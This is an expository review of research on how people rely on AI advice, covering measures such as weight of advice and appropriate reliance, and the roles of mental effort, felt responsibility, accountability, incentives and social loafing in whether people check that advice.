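# Mental Effort and Felt Accountability in Decisions Made with AI Advice

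## The terms and how they are measured

A person who makes decisions with advice from an AI system has to judge in each case whether to rely on their own view, the system or someone else. Judging this well takes effort, which people do not always make. Psychologists, computer scientists and management researchers study what motivates people to make this effort, and in particular whether they try harder when they feel responsible for the outcome or expect to answer for it.

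Suppose an AI system has ranked forty job applications for a recruiter. She can accept the ranking and invite the top five, or reject it and choose her own five. The *reliance decision* is her choice of whose judgement to follow. *Scrutiny* is testing advice against the evidence or one's own reasoning before accepting or rejecting it. The recruiter could do this by opening the applications and comparing them with the job's requirements. Scrutiny takes time and attention, and she may skip it whichever way she decides, since people can reject advice as thoughtlessly as they accept it.

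In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) ran an experiment with a dashboard of this kind. They were worried about *automation bias*, the tendency to use a machine's output instead of seeking and weighing information oneself. European data protection law gives applicants a right not to face a decision based solely on automated processing, and a recruiter who approves whatever the system proposes meets that requirement in form only. Participants who verified the system's output more intensively also picked more suitable applicants. This correlation doesn't establish that verification improved their choices, because conscientious people may do both.

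The recruiter could also start accepting fewer recommendations without thinking any harder, because she has come to dislike the system. She could think harder and still pick the wrong people. If the system is better at the job than she is, she could improve her decisions by accepting every recommendation without reading it. Accepting less advice, thinking harder and deciding better are separate results, and a measure of one is a poor measure of the others.

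### The advice experiment

Most of the evidence on reliance comes from what psychologists call the judge-advisor system. The participant, who is the judge, answers a question alone, sees advice, and then answers again. In *Advice-Taking for Objective Face Age Estimates Relative to Subjective Face Trustworthiness Estimates*, for example, people looked at a face and rated its trustworthiness from 0 to 100. They then saw their rating again, along with a second number presented as advice, and could revise their answer. The advice was the average rating of 199 earlier participants, though the screen did not show its source.

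The procedure is much the same with AI advice. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) gave participants a short profile of a person, with details such as age, education, occupation and weekly working hours, and asked them to predict whether that person earned more than 50,000 dollars a year. Participants rated their confidence, read the AI's prediction with a brief explanation, and then predicted again. The researchers chose tasks that people working alone get right 60 to 70% of the time and set the AI's accuracy at 70%, so participants had some reason to listen to the AI despite plenty of reason for doubt.

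The alternative is to show the case and the advice together. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on reliance and found that 20 used the two-step procedure and four used the simultaneous one, with some using both. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) gives the main reason for preferring the two-step procedure. A researcher who knows what people predicted before they saw the advice can compare their final decisions with what the person or the AI would have achieved alone, and with what the best combination of both judgements would have achieved. If the recruiter sees the ranking and the applications at the same time and agrees with the ranking, she may have followed it or reached the same view on her own.

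However, the two-step procedure makes every participant form a view first, a step that a recruiter with a finished ranking in front of her can skip. Results from such experiments may therefore make people look more independent than they are at work. The procedure can also produce a *salient disagreement*, a conflict between two judgements that is hard to overlook, as when someone who has just typed 40 then reads 60. A recruiter who never formed a view does not face this conflict, because she has no judgement of her own to compare with the ranking.

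### Weight of advice

For numerical answers, the usual measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − initial answer) / (advice − initial answer)

If the initial answer is 40, the advice is 60 and the final answer is 55, the person has moved 15 of the 20 points towards the advice, so the weight is 15/20 = 0.75. A person who ignores the advice scores 0, one who moves halfway to it scores 0.5 and one who adopts it scores 1. Moving away from the advice gives a negative number, and overshooting it gives a number above 1. If the advice equals the initial answer, the denominator is zero and the weight is undefined.

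People mostly move less than halfway from their initial estimate toward the advice. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. On average, people moved 32% of the distance when the description of the adviser suggested poor advice, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested good advice.

*In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* repeats a warning by the psychologists Soll and Larrick that a mean weight can make it look as if everybody compromises when people in fact use a mixture of strategies. A mean weight of 0.3 can come from ten people who each move 30% of the way toward the advice, or from three who adopt it entirely and seven who ignore it.

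The formula also leaves out the correct answer, so the weight in the example is 0.75 whether moving from 40 to 55 makes the person more or less accurate. The move cuts the person's error from 18 points to 3 if the correct answer is 58, but raises it from 2 points to 13 if the correct answer is 42.

### Appropriate reliance

In yes/no tasks, researchers can take into account whether the advice was correct. *Overreliance* means following AI advice that is wrong, and *underreliance* means rejecting AI advice that is right. Raees and Papangelis adopt a definition from earlier work, in which people rely appropriately when they can tell right advice from wrong and act on the difference. Reliance is a behaviour, so it is distinct from trust, which is an attitude. For example, someone may have to use a system they distrust.

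*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sets out the four possible outcomes when the first answer and the advice conflict. For example, suppose the recruiter judges 100 applicants as suitable or unsuitable. On her own, she is right about 70, the AI is right about 80, and the two disagree about 30.

| Her first answer | AI advice | What she does | Outcome | Applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Changes her answer | Correct AI reliance | 12 |
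| Wrong | Right | Keeps her answer | Incorrect self-reliance (underreliance) | 8 |
| Right | Wrong | Keeps her answer | Correct self-reliance | 7 |
| Right | Wrong | Changes her answer | Overreliance | 3 |

Two shares summarise the table. *Relative AI reliance* is the share of wrong first answers that she corrected when the advice was right. She corrected 12 out of 20, or 0.6. *Relative self-reliance* is the share of right first answers that she kept when the advice was wrong. She kept 7 out of 10, or 0.7. Someone who always accepted right advice and rejected wrong advice would score 1 on both.

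Despite her respectable reliance scores, she judged 79 applicants correctly, one fewer than the AI alone. These were the 60 that she and the AI both got right from the start, the 12 where she corrected her answer, and the 7 where she rightly kept it. If she had accepted every recommendation, she would have got 80 right, scoring 1 on relative AI reliance and 0 on relative self-reliance.

The 70 applicants on whom she and the AI agreed are excluded from the calculation, because nobody can infer reliance when the advice did not contradict her answer. She and the AI were both wrong about ten of them. A careful look at those applications might have helped, but neither share would have reflected it.

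The two shares also don't measure effort, because they only count answers, and a person can reach the same answer with a great deal of thought or none. A recruiter who tosses a coin at every disagreement will score about 0.5 on both. Always accepting the advice gives 1 and 0, always refusing it gives 0 and 1, and neither policy takes any thought. An experienced recruiter might score close to 1 on both after a glance at each file, while a beginner studies a file for twenty minutes and keeps the wrong answer.

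### Invested mental effort

The idea of effort as something a person puts in, distinct from how hard the task is, owes much to the Israeli psychologist Gavriel Salomon, who studied how children learn from television and books. Salomon (1983), in *The Differential Investment of Mental Effort in Learning from Different Sources*, defined the amount of invested mental effort as the number of non-automatic elaborations a person applies to a unit of material. An elaboration is a piece of mental work on the material, such as drawing an inference from it or relating it to something one knows. *Salomons model voor het leren van de televisie en uit boeken*, a Dutch replication study by Beentjes (1988), explains "non-automatic" using the example of someone reading that article. A practised reader takes in the sentences with hardly any effort, but has to make an effort to look for contradictions in the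 argument. Similarly, the recruiter can read "suitable" beside a name without investing any effort, and she may put very little into a difficult application if she leaves it to the machine.

Salomon held that how much mental effort people invest depends on how demanding the material seems and how capable they feel of handling it. People who feel capable exert themselves only if the material seems demanding, while people who doubt themselves do so only if it seems easy enough to make the effort worthwhile. *Television Is Still "Easy" and Print Is Still "Tough"?* (2018), a review of later research on the idea, describes his central study with sixth-graders. The children first gave their views of television and print, and a week later they either watched a silent film or read a comparable text. The readers reported more effort and did better on a test afterwards. Children who felt more capable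 reported more effort if they read the text but less if they watched the film.

Attempts to replicate Salomon's findings had mixed results. Beentjes gave Salomon's questionnaires to 140 Dutch pupils, who also reported putting more effort into books, but the difference was small (2.65 against 2.51 on a four-point scale). According to the 2018 review, Beentjes's research did not reproduce the links between confidence and effort. The review also found that Salomon's concept had largely dropped out of the literature by sometime in the 1990s, perhaps because concepts such as cognitive load absorbed it. Salomon's definition is still useful for studying AI advice, but the evidence for his account of what makes people invest effort is weaker and comes from schoolchildren.

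Elaborations can't be observed, so every measure of effort is indirect. Salomon used a questionnaire, which in Beentjes's translated version includes items such as how much trouble a child takes to understand a nature documentary. Salomon and his co-author Leigh defended this method by arguing that effort is intentional, so people can report it through introspection, and that the answers had agreed with the theory. The second argument is rather circular if the same answers are supposed to test the theory. Later researchers use shorter scales. *Timing and Frequency of Mental Effort Measurement* describes a nine-point item by the educational psychologist Fred Paas on how much mental effort people invested in a task, and an eleven-point item on how hard they were trying. The two items may not measure the same thing. Paas and colleagues define mental effort as the capacity people allocate to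 meet the demands of a task, so a high rating can reflect the task's difficulty as well as a person's willingness to try.

*Television viewing versus reading* (2009), the online edition of a 1993 article, provides direct evidence that self-report can mislead. In its experiment, fourth- and sixth-graders watched one story and read another. The researchers measured effort by asking Salomon's questions afterwards and by timing the children's responses to a secondary task during the story, on the principle that people respond more slowly to a second task when the first takes more effort. The children's answers indicated that reading took more effort, but their reaction times indicated that television did. Ratings can also stay level while people's vigilance falls.

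Behaviour is harder to embellish than self-reports. Computers can log how long someone takes over a decision and which pieces of information they open, and the verification scores used by Kupfer and colleagues are a measure of this kind. But people may take a long time because they are distracted or confused. Kupfer and colleagues cite earlier research in which people given incorrect advice took longer and were less accurate than people given none. People may also open a document without reading it, and an expert may need to open only one.

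Mental effort can also be measured physiologically. In *Measuring the Effect of Mental Workload and Explanations on Appropriate AI Reliance*, Zhang, Ketenci Argin and colleagues (2024) fitted 34 people with 32-electrode caps for electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity at the scalp. Participants identified objects in noisy pictures, first alone and then with an AI's answer. EEG spares people from rating each decision, which could distract them. In this experiment it measured the workload each picture caused, which the researchers used as a sign of how difficult the person found the decision. They found much more overreliance on the AI at high workload than at low. It is more plausible that hard pictures both strained people and left them unable to spot the AI's mistakes than that the signal measured scrutiny, which would imply that close scrutiny makes people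 more likely to accept wrong advice.

### Responsibility and accountability

*Felt responsibility* is a person's own sense that a decision and its outcome are theirs. The recruiter may feel that the shortlist is hers and that a bad hire would be her doing, even if nobody is watching. *An accountability account* (Hall, Frink and Buckley, 2015), a review of research on accountability in organisations, describes *felt accountability* as the expectation that an audience will evaluate one's decisions or actions, with rewards or sanctions depending on the verdict. The person must believe that this evaluation might happen, even if it never does, and that someone may ask for an explanation. A recruiter whose hires feed into an annual score, but who never expects to be asked about any of them, is evaluated but is not accountable in this full sense.

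Hall and colleagues note that some authors use "responsibility" and "accountability" interchangeably, and that many treat responsibility as a component of accountability, in which case people can serve as their own audience. The distinction is useful for decisions made with AI advice because someone can feel accountable for a decision without feeling responsible for it. For example, a recruiter may feel that the system made the choice and still know that her manager will question her about it.

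Hall and colleagues also stress that accountability is a state of mind, and that people under the same formal rules perceive and handle them differently. *Imposed accountability* is the demand itself, made by an employer or an experimenter, whether or not the person feels accountable. Being told that one is responsible likewise differs from feeling responsible. Kupfer and colleagues told one group of participants that they were responsible for the decision. Unexpectedly, this group did not verify the AI's output more intensively, whereas participants who were told about possible system errors did. Because telling people that they are responsible may not make them feel responsible, the result is stronger evidence against the instruction than against the idea that felt responsibility motivates checking.

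Accountability demands differ in what a person must answer for. Under *process accountability*, a recruiter must justify how she chose her shortlist. Under *outcome accountability*, her manager looks only at how the new employees turn out, so she could accept a good AI system's ranking without reading it and still be judged favorably.

### Omission and commission errors

Researchers distinguish two kinds of error caused by automation bias. An *omission error* is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. For example, a job requires a driving licence, but the system does not check for one, and the recruiter invites an applicant to interview whose form clearly states that he has none. A *commission error* is following a machine's wrong instruction even though available evidence contradicts it. For example, the system marks an applicant as lacking the required degree, and the recruiter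 rejects her although the certificate is in her file.

A commission error is a case of overreliance, and it lowers relative self-reliance if the recruiter's first answer was right. Omission errors are harder to count with the measures of advice-taking, because the machine gave no warning for her to accept or refuse. To detect them, an experimenter has to plant problems that the machine misses and see who finds them. People who make commission errors may still have checked the advice. Kupfer and colleagues note from earlier research that some people look up the necessary information and still follow the wrong advice. In a log of opened documents, these people would appear to have scrutinized it.

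## When checking advice is worth the effort

A recruiter who accepts an AI's ranking of forty applications without reading them may be careless, or she may have judged that reading them was not worth the effort. Economists treat mental effort as something people weigh against the benefits they expect. If people treat AI advice this way, they will check it when checking is easy, when a mistake would have serious consequences, or when the advice looks likely to be wrong, and will otherwise accept it.

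### Why a person may follow the weaker adviser

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, turn this idea into a small model, which builds on earlier work by the computer scientist Gagan Bansal and others. In each case a person sees the AI's answer and either accepts it or solves the task alone. A correct decision earns a reward γ and a wrong one costs a penalty β. Solving the task also costs effort, λ, whether or not the answer turns out to be right. The AI is right with probability P_AI, and the person working alone would be right with probability P_H. The expected payoffs are:

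accept: P_AI·γ − (1 − P_AI)·β

solve: P_H·γ − (1 − P_H)·β − λ

A person who wants the higher payoff accepts the AI's answer whenever

P_AI ≥ P_H − λ/(γ + β)

If deciding took no effort, the last term would be zero and the person would accept the advice only when the AI was at least as accurate as they were. Because deciding takes effort, they will also accept advice from a somewhat less accurate AI. Suppose the recruiter gains 5 for a correct decision, loses 5 for a wrong one and counts the effort of deciding as a loss of 1. On her own she would be right 80% of the time, and the AI is right 72% of the time. Accepting is worth 0.72 × 5 − 0.28 × 5 = 2.2. Deciding for herself is worth 0.80 × 5 − 0.20 × 5 − 1 = 2.0, so she accepts, even though her own judgement is better. With these payoffs she would follow any system that was right at least 70% of the time. If the reward and the penalty were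 50 each, the minimum accuracy she required would rise to 79% and she would decide for herself.

Holstein and colleagues call this overreliance, using the word in a slightly different sense from following wrong advice. The recruiter relies too much because she defers to a less accurate judge, even in the 72% of cases where the advice is right. From her own point of view she has made no mistake, since the effort is a real burden to her. The extra errors harm her employer, who would rather she had done the work. Holstein and colleagues therefore attribute the problem to the incentives, and argue that better explanations or training would not remove it.

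The argument assumes that the person knows both probabilities and acts on them consistently, and Holstein and colleagues acknowledge that real people do neither reliably. The model also has no option between accepting the answer and starting over, although much real scrutiny consists of reviewing an existing answer.

Their remedy is a bonus, θ, for people who solve a task alone and get it right. The condition for accepting becomes

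P_AI ≥ P_H + (θ·P_H − λ)/(γ + β)

If the bonus θ equals λ/P_H, the fraction is zero and the person defers exactly when the AI is at least as accurate. For the recruiter, that bonus is 1/0.8 = 1.25. She would earn it 80% of the time, so it would be worth 1 on average, just enough to offset her effort. A larger bonus would tempt her to decide cases that she should leave to the AI.

### What happened when people were paid to think

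Holstein and colleagues tested the idea on 180 people in the United States, recruited through the online panel Prolific. Participants had to identify the object in each of 30 distorted photographs, choosing from 16 categories. People and the AI did about equally well on ten of the photographs, the AI did better on another ten, and people did better on the remaining ten. Participants had five minutes for the whole set, so spending longer on one photograph left less time for the others. They saw the AI's answer and its confidence on a four-level scale. They could accept the answer or click through to a second screen, where the answer was no longer shown, and choose a category themselves.

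Each participant worked under one of three pay schemes:

- *Fixed reward:* 6 pence for every correct answer, however the participant reached it.
- *Uniform bonus:* 3 pence for every correct answer, plus 3 pence if the participant had solved the photograph alone.
- *Targeted bonus:* 3 pence for every correct answer, plus 6 pence for solving alone, but only on photographs where the AI's confidence was low.

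The most that anyone could earn from correct answers was £1.80 under all three schemes.

| | Fixed reward | Uniform bonus | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs answered (of 30) | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |
| AI's answer accepted without an attempt | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Chose to solve, then gave the AI's answer | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |
| Accuracy overall | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Accuracy where people and AI do equally well | 61.3% | 60.1% | 59.9% |
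| Accuracy where the AI does better | 81.4% | 84.1% | 87.1% |
| Accuracy where people do better | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |

The bonuses strongly affected how often people accepted advice. Participants with the targeted bonus accepted the AI's answer on 10% of the photographs that carried a bonus and 45% of those that didn't, so they were responding to the money rather than rejecting the AI's advice in general.

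The effect on accuracy is much less certain. Overall accuracy was about one percentage point lower with the uniform bonus than with the fixed reward, and one point higher with the targeted bonus. Holstein and colleagues report both differences as highly significant, using a test that gives more weight to participants whose results are more precise. But each difference is only about a tenth of a standard deviation, and with 60 people in each group, an ordinary t-test would need roughly 0.36 to reach significance. Even the gain on photographs that people read better than the AI, at 0.25, would not be significant. The drop in acceptance, at 1.3 to 1.6 standard deviations, easily would be.

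The uniform bonus also gave people a reason to cheat. Participants could look at the AI's answer, click "solve", enter the same answer and collect the extra 3 pence if it was right. Holstein and colleagues found many more matching answers under the uniform bonus, and some participants wrote that they had solved photographs themselves to get the payment even when they agreed with the AI. A match does not prove copying, but an employer who pays for independent thinking can see only the click and the answer, which people can produce without thinking.

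Participants with the targeted bonus reported a higher mental load and answered fewer photographs than those with the fixed reward. The higher load accounted for about a quarter of that reduction. They seem to have worked harder for an uncertain gain in accuracy. Such a bonus would be harder to set outside the laboratory, because an employer would need to know how much effort a case takes and how likely each employee is to get it right. Holstein and colleagues see more promise in medical diagnosis, legal review and content moderation, where organisations log individual decisions and eventually learn the outcomes, than in jobs with fixed salaries or results that take years to appear.

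### A rule for checking

The same reasoning can cover a person who looks over the AI's advice and then decides whether to keep it. The formula below is only an illustration and does not come from a published study:

value of checking = [p·q − (1 − p)·f]·S − c

Here p is the chance that the advice is wrong, q is the chance that a check would correct it, and f is the chance that a check would lead the person to reject correct advice. S is how much better off the person is with a right decision than with a wrong one, and c is how much worse off the effort of checking leaves them.

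The bracket comes from comparing the two policies. Someone who accepts the advice without checking is right with probability 1 − p. Someone who checks is right if they correct wrong advice or leave right advice alone, which has probability p·q + (1 − p)·(1 − f). Subtracting the first probability from the second gives p·q − (1 − p)·f. Setting S = γ + β and c = λ gives the comparison that Holstein and colleagues make, with the person's accuracy split into errors corrected and errors introduced.

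Suppose the advice is wrong 10% of the time, a check would catch half of the errors, and it would spoil 2% of the good advice. Checking then raises the chance of a right decision by 0.10 × 0.5 − 0.90 × 0.02 = 0.032, or about three percentage points. If the effort costs 1, checking pays only when the stake is above 1/0.032, or about 31. The answer changes sharply with p:

| Chance that the advice is wrong | Gain in accuracy from checking | Stake needed if effort costs 1 |
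|---|---|---|
| 3% | −0.4 points | none is large enough |
| 5% | 0.6 points | 167 |
| 10% | 3.2 points | 31 |
| 20% | 8.4 points | 12 |
| 30% | 13.6 points | 7 |

When the advice is wrong less than about 4% of the time, this person's checks introduce more errors than they remove. Raising the stake would only make checking more harmful. A more skilled checker, with a higher q or a lower f, could still improve on the same system's advice.

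Accountability could raise S. A recruiter who expects to explain a bad hire to her manager has more to lose from a wrong decision, although her stake is social rather than monetary. Felt responsibility could also change S. Suppose her stake in avoiding a bad shortlist would be 40 if she felt fully responsible for it, but she feels that half of the blame belongs to the system. Her stake falls to 20, below the threshold of 31, and she skips a check that she would otherwise have made.

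The recruiter also has to guess p before she checks, because the purpose of the check is to find out whether this particular recommendation is wrong. The system's average error rate is a poor guide to a single case. She may base her guess on the system's stated confidence, how unusual the application is, or whether the recommendation conflicts with her first impression. If she guesses 5% when the true figure is 10%, she will think the stake has to exceed 167 for checking to be worthwhile, when 31 would be enough. If she feels sure that the advice is right, her bracket is zero or negative, and no increase in accountability gives her an accuracy-related reason to check.

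### Making checks cheaper or more costly

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of this account in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. Earlier experiments had found that people followed wrong AI advice just as often when it came with an explanation. Some researchers concluded that overreliance was built into human thinking, but Vasconcelos and colleagues suspected that the explanations had been too much work to check. In one earlier experiment, people estimated the calories in a photographed meal, and the AI explained its own estimate by listing the calories in each ingredient. Checking that list takes about as much effort as estimating the calories oneself.

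In five studies, 731 participants had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. When the maze was easy, explanations made no difference to how often participants followed wrong advice. As the mazes became harder, and took more work to solve alone, explanations reduced overreliance, and they reduced it further when they were easier to follow. In the fourth study, 114 participants relied less on wrong advice when a correct answer paid more. The last study used a method from research on mental effort to estimate how much money explanations were worth to participants, who valued them more when the maze was hard or the explanation was simple.

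All of this fits the cost-benefit account well, but mazes are unusually favourable to it. Someone who traces the suggested path will find out whether it leads to the exit, so q is close to 1 and f is close to 0. A recruiter can read a whole application and still not know whether the applicant would be good at the job. Making checks easier should help her less, because checking is less likely to reveal the truth.

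Evidence on time pressure fits the cost-benefit account less comfortably. In *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026), participants answered reasoning puzzles with a tempting wrong answer and could consult an AI chat if they wished. Without telling them, the researchers made the AI give right answers to some puzzles and wrong answers to others. In one experiment with 485 people, about half had 30 seconds for each puzzle and the rest had no time limit. A deadline makes careful thought harder, so under the cost-benefit account, people with a deadline should be more likely to accept the AI's answers uncritically.

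Shaw and Nave did not find that a deadline made people rely more on the AI. Participants who opened the chat followed wrong advice 72% of the time under the deadline and 75% of the time without it. Participants also opened the chat slightly less often under the deadline, on 50% of puzzles against 54%. The deadline did reduce accuracy, from 47% to 33%, on a puzzle that everyone had to solve without the AI. One could defend the account by arguing that typing a question into a chat also takes time, so the deadline made both asking the AI and reasoning alone harder. This defence would be weaker for an AI recommendation that appears on the screen unasked.

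### Guessing whether the advice is wrong

People seem to adjust their effort to the chance of an error when they can see it. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025; revised August 2026), 1,501 participants judged whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true or false. For each statement, they saw a probability that it was true from OpenAI's GPT-4o, one of the best models available when the experiment ran in 2024. The researchers had calibrated these probabilities, so that 70% of the statements marked "70%" were true. Participants could search the web, and they earned 35 cents for each correct classification plus a chance at $20 that grew with their accuracy.

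Participants spent an average of 47 seconds on each statement. They spent about 40% less time when the AI gave a probability of 100% than when it gave 50%. This is consistent with the checking rule, since checking a statement marked 100% would correct almost nothing. In a second experiment, Agarwal and colleagues compared statements with and without the AI's probability. Seeing the probability reduced time spent, web searches and reported use of outside sources by 9 to 11%.

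Thinking less barely reduced what participants knew. The researchers estimated how often participants would have been right using only their own information, and seeing the AI's probability lowered this by 0.1 percentage points. The drop was larger, at 2.7 points, for statements that the AI rated less than 25% likely to be true.

The participants' larger problem was overruling the AI too often. Whenever the AI put the probability below 33% or above 69%, they would have been right more often if they had followed it. For example, participants who saw a probability of 81% classified 78% of those statements correctly, but would have got 81% right by calling them all true. In terms of the checking rule, they spoiled good advice more often than they corrected bad advice, even without counting the time they spent.

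Agarwal and colleagues traced this mostly to overconfidence. Of the statements participants called certainly false, 29% were true. The researchers estimated that correcting people's overconfidence in their own information would have raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting their neglect of the AI's information would have raised it by only 0.1. In earlier research by Agarwal and others, radiologists showed the reverse pattern, judging their own information soundly but giving the AI too little weight. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may know their own abilities better and be more suspicious of outside advice. If so, amateurs in online experiments and professionals at work may misjudge different parts of the calculation.

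As AI systems become more accurate, p falls and fewer checks are worthwhile. Agarwal and colleagues estimated how their results would change with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading OpenAI model of mid-2026. With web access, it classified 86% of the statements correctly, compared with 73% for GPT-4o. The best division of labour would have sent people 46% of the statements with GPT-4o, but only 14% with GPT-5.6 Sol. Compared with letting the AI decide everything, involving people would have added 2.3 percentage points of accuracy with GPT-4o and 0.4 with GPT-5.6 Sol. These are projections from the behaviour of the 2024 participants, who never worked with the newer model. They also concern neutral factual statements with a known answer, where nobody needs a human decision for its own sake.

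### Raising the stakes

The most encouraging evidence on incentives comes from another experiment by Shaw and Nave. They recruited 450 people to solve the same kind of puzzles with the optional AI chat. Around half earned 20 cents and an entry into a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately after each puzzle whether they were right. The others received neither payment for accuracy nor feedback.

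Among participants who opened the chat, those with payment and feedback rejected wrong advice 42% of the time, compared with 20% in the other group. They also accepted right advice slightly more often, 92% against 88%. They became better at telling good advice from bad, which is better than rejecting the AI's advice more often in general. Their accuracy also rose, from 31% to 46% when the AI was wrong and from 69% to 81% when it was right.

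This experiment does not show how much of the improvement was due to money. Payment raises S. Feedback shows people how well they are doing and that the AI is sometimes wrong, which could correct a guess of p that was too low. A person might respond to feedback alone, or ignore a payment if they had no reason to doubt the AI. Participants with payment and feedback also did better on the puzzle without the AI, where they were right 64% of the time, compared with 42% for the others. They may have become better at rejecting wrong advice largely because they had become better at the puzzles. Even with both inducements, participants followed more than half of the wrong advice they received.

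Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, varied the financial stakes without giving feedback. They asked people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and chose an AI model that answered nearly all the questions wrong. Participants could always decline to answer. In the experiments with stakes, some participants gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining, while others had no money at stake.

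In the first of these experiments, which had 812 participants, people were a little more careful with the AI when money was at stake. They asked for its advice on 4.9 of the six questions instead of 5.4, and their accuracy rose from 10% to 17%. But accuracy also rose among people who had no access to the AI, from 28% to 33%. The two gains were statistically indistinguishable, so the AI's harm to accuracy was essentially unchanged.

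Marcoccia and colleagues wondered whether participants had forgotten about the money, which the instructions mentioned only once, so in the next experiment they reminded people of it before every question. The stakes then raised accuracy from 11% to 16% for people with access to the AI and had no effect on those without it. In a further experiment, which displayed the AI's answer automatically, the stakes raised accuracy from 7% to 14%. So money can have an effect specific to AI advice, at least when people have the money in mind, but their accuracy was still far below that of people who had never seen the advice.

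In the 812-person experiment, participants could decline to answer a question at no cost. Those with money at stake declined 21% of the questions without the AI but only 2% with it. Together with an accuracy of 17%, this implies that those with the AI lost about 6 cents per question. They answered partly because they didn't expect to make mistakes. Their average confidence rating was 74, compared with 38 for those with money at stake but no AI.

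Raising the stakes alone does little when people are confident in bad advice, because the stake multiplies their own estimate of what a check would gain, and that estimate is close to zero. The film questions are an extreme case, because the advice was almost always wrong and participants could hardly have checked it from memory. The stake was also only 10 cents either way, far less than a doctor or a recruiter faces, and a larger sum might have made people more suspicious. But people have better reason to trust a system that is usually right than they had to trust this one, so its few errors may be even harder to notice.

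### Misjudging the effort

The remaining term in the rule, c, is how taxing the effort is. People may know best how tiring a task is while they are doing it, but they have to decide whether to do it before they start. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, studied how well people predict what AI saves them. Their three studies had 2,691 participants and used 24 tasks that each take less than five minutes without help, such as doing a sum, naming Olympic medallists or editing text.

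One group of participants predicted how much time and effort the tasks would take with and without an AI chatbot. Other participants then did the tasks. People expected the chatbot to save 55.7 seconds per task, but it saved only 7.5 seconds, which is too small a saving to rule out chance. On the easier tasks, it made people about ten seconds slower. Writing the request took longer than reading the reply, and 41% of requests were copied straight from the instructions.

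People also expected to save more effort than they did. On a seven-point scale, they predicted that the chatbot would reduce effort by 0.90 points, but the actual reduction was 0.62. They were accurate about the effort of working with the chatbot but overestimated the effort of working alone (2.66 predicted, 2.36 actual). With time, they predicted quite accurately how long they would need on their own but thought that the chatbot would be faster than it was.

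If people overestimate the effort of checking advice in the same way, they will skip checks that would have been worthwhile. Yu and colleagues did not test this, because their participants chose whether to hand over a task, not whether to examine an answer they already had. Both choices require people to predict how unpleasant it will be to think for themselves, but an answer already on the screen takes no effort to obtain, so accepting it does save time.

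People did not correct this error with experience. In Yu and colleagues' last study, some participants did two tasks with the chatbot and others did them alone. Everyone then chose whether to use the chatbot for two easy tasks. Those who had started with the chatbot used it for 45% of the later tasks, compared with 28% among those who had started alone. They were also less likely to agree that the easy tasks would be faster without it. People who always use the AI don't find out how little effort a task would take without it.

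## How AI advice affects felt responsibility and effort

By the checking rule, a recruiter who feels that an AI system shares the blame for a bad shortlist has less reason to check its ranking. This explanation depends on two claims, that AI advice makes people feel less responsible and that people who feel less responsible put in less effort. Either claim could be true without the other. The recruiter might feel less responsible for the ranking and still read every application out of professional pride, or feel fully responsible and be too tired to read any.

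In psychology, *diffusion of responsibility* means that a person feels less responsible when others share the responsibility. *Social loafing* means that people put in less effort when they pool their work, and *cognitive loafing* is the same drop in effort on tasks that require thought. Most of the evidence on effort comes from groups of people working without machines.

### Loafing in human groups

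Weldon and Gargano (1985), in *Cognitive effort in additive task groups*, tested whether people think less when they share responsibility for a judgement. In their first experiment, 23 men evaluated a series of job descriptions. Those who believed they shared responsibility for the task produced fewer evaluations and used simpler strategies than those who believed they were solely responsible. In the second experiment, 41 men and women did the same task. People with sole responsibility used more of the information in the descriptions than those who shared it, and a linear model predicted their ratings better.

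The researchers inferred effort from the pattern of ratings. A linear model treats each rating as a weighted sum of the job's features. If the descriptions gave pay, hours and travel time, for example, the model would be:

rating = a + b₁·pay + b₂·hours + b₃·travel time + error

A researcher fits this equation to one person's ratings of many jobs. If b₁ is large and the other weights are close to zero, the person probably considered only the pay, which is easier than weighing all three. A large error term suggests that the person followed no consistent rule.

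Neither sign is conclusive. Someone may think carefully about travel time and decide that it doesn't matter to them. A linear model can perfectly predict the choices of someone who goes by pay alone, but it will fit badly for someone who thinks harder and accepts long hours only when the pay is high. The two signs are more convincing together, as in the second experiment, but the samples were very small. Other researchers have found the same effect, though. Shepperd's (1993) review of research on loafing, *Productivity Loss in Performance Groups*, lists a 1988 study by Weldon and Gargano among several that found it in mental tasks, such as evaluating poems, solving mazes and watching for signals.

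The research began in the late nineteenth century, when the French agricultural engineer Max Ringelmann found that people pulled harder on a rope alone than in a group. Group members may have pulled at different times, so later researchers designed experiments that ruled out this explanation. Shepperd describes one from 1981 in which people wearing blindfolds and headphones were asked to shout as loudly as they could. They always shouted alone, but they shouted less loudly when they believed others were shouting with them. The difference disappeared when the experimenters gave them individual microphones and told them that their own volume could be identified.

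Identifying people's work seems to increase their effort only if someone can also evaluate the work. In a 1985 experiment, people listed as many uses as they could for an object. Those whose lists were identifiable worked harder than those whose lists were anonymous, but only if they believed everyone had the same object, so an experimenter could compare the lists. People also loaf when their contribution seems unnecessary. In a 1983 experiment, people pumping air towards a set target put in less effort when they had a capable partner who worked hard.

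These experiments do not isolate felt responsibility. Telling people that they share a task may make them feel less responsible, but it also makes their own work harder to evaluate and less obviously needed. The best evidence that people can be motivated without others evaluating them comes from a 1987 experiment in which some participants expected to learn how well earlier participants had done. They produced more ideas than those without this standard, even when they believed that nobody else could identify their contributions. They seem to have wanted to do well in their own eyes, which is closer to felt responsibility than to fear of a bad evaluation. However, the experiment varied whether participants could judge their own work, not whether they felt that the outcome was their own.

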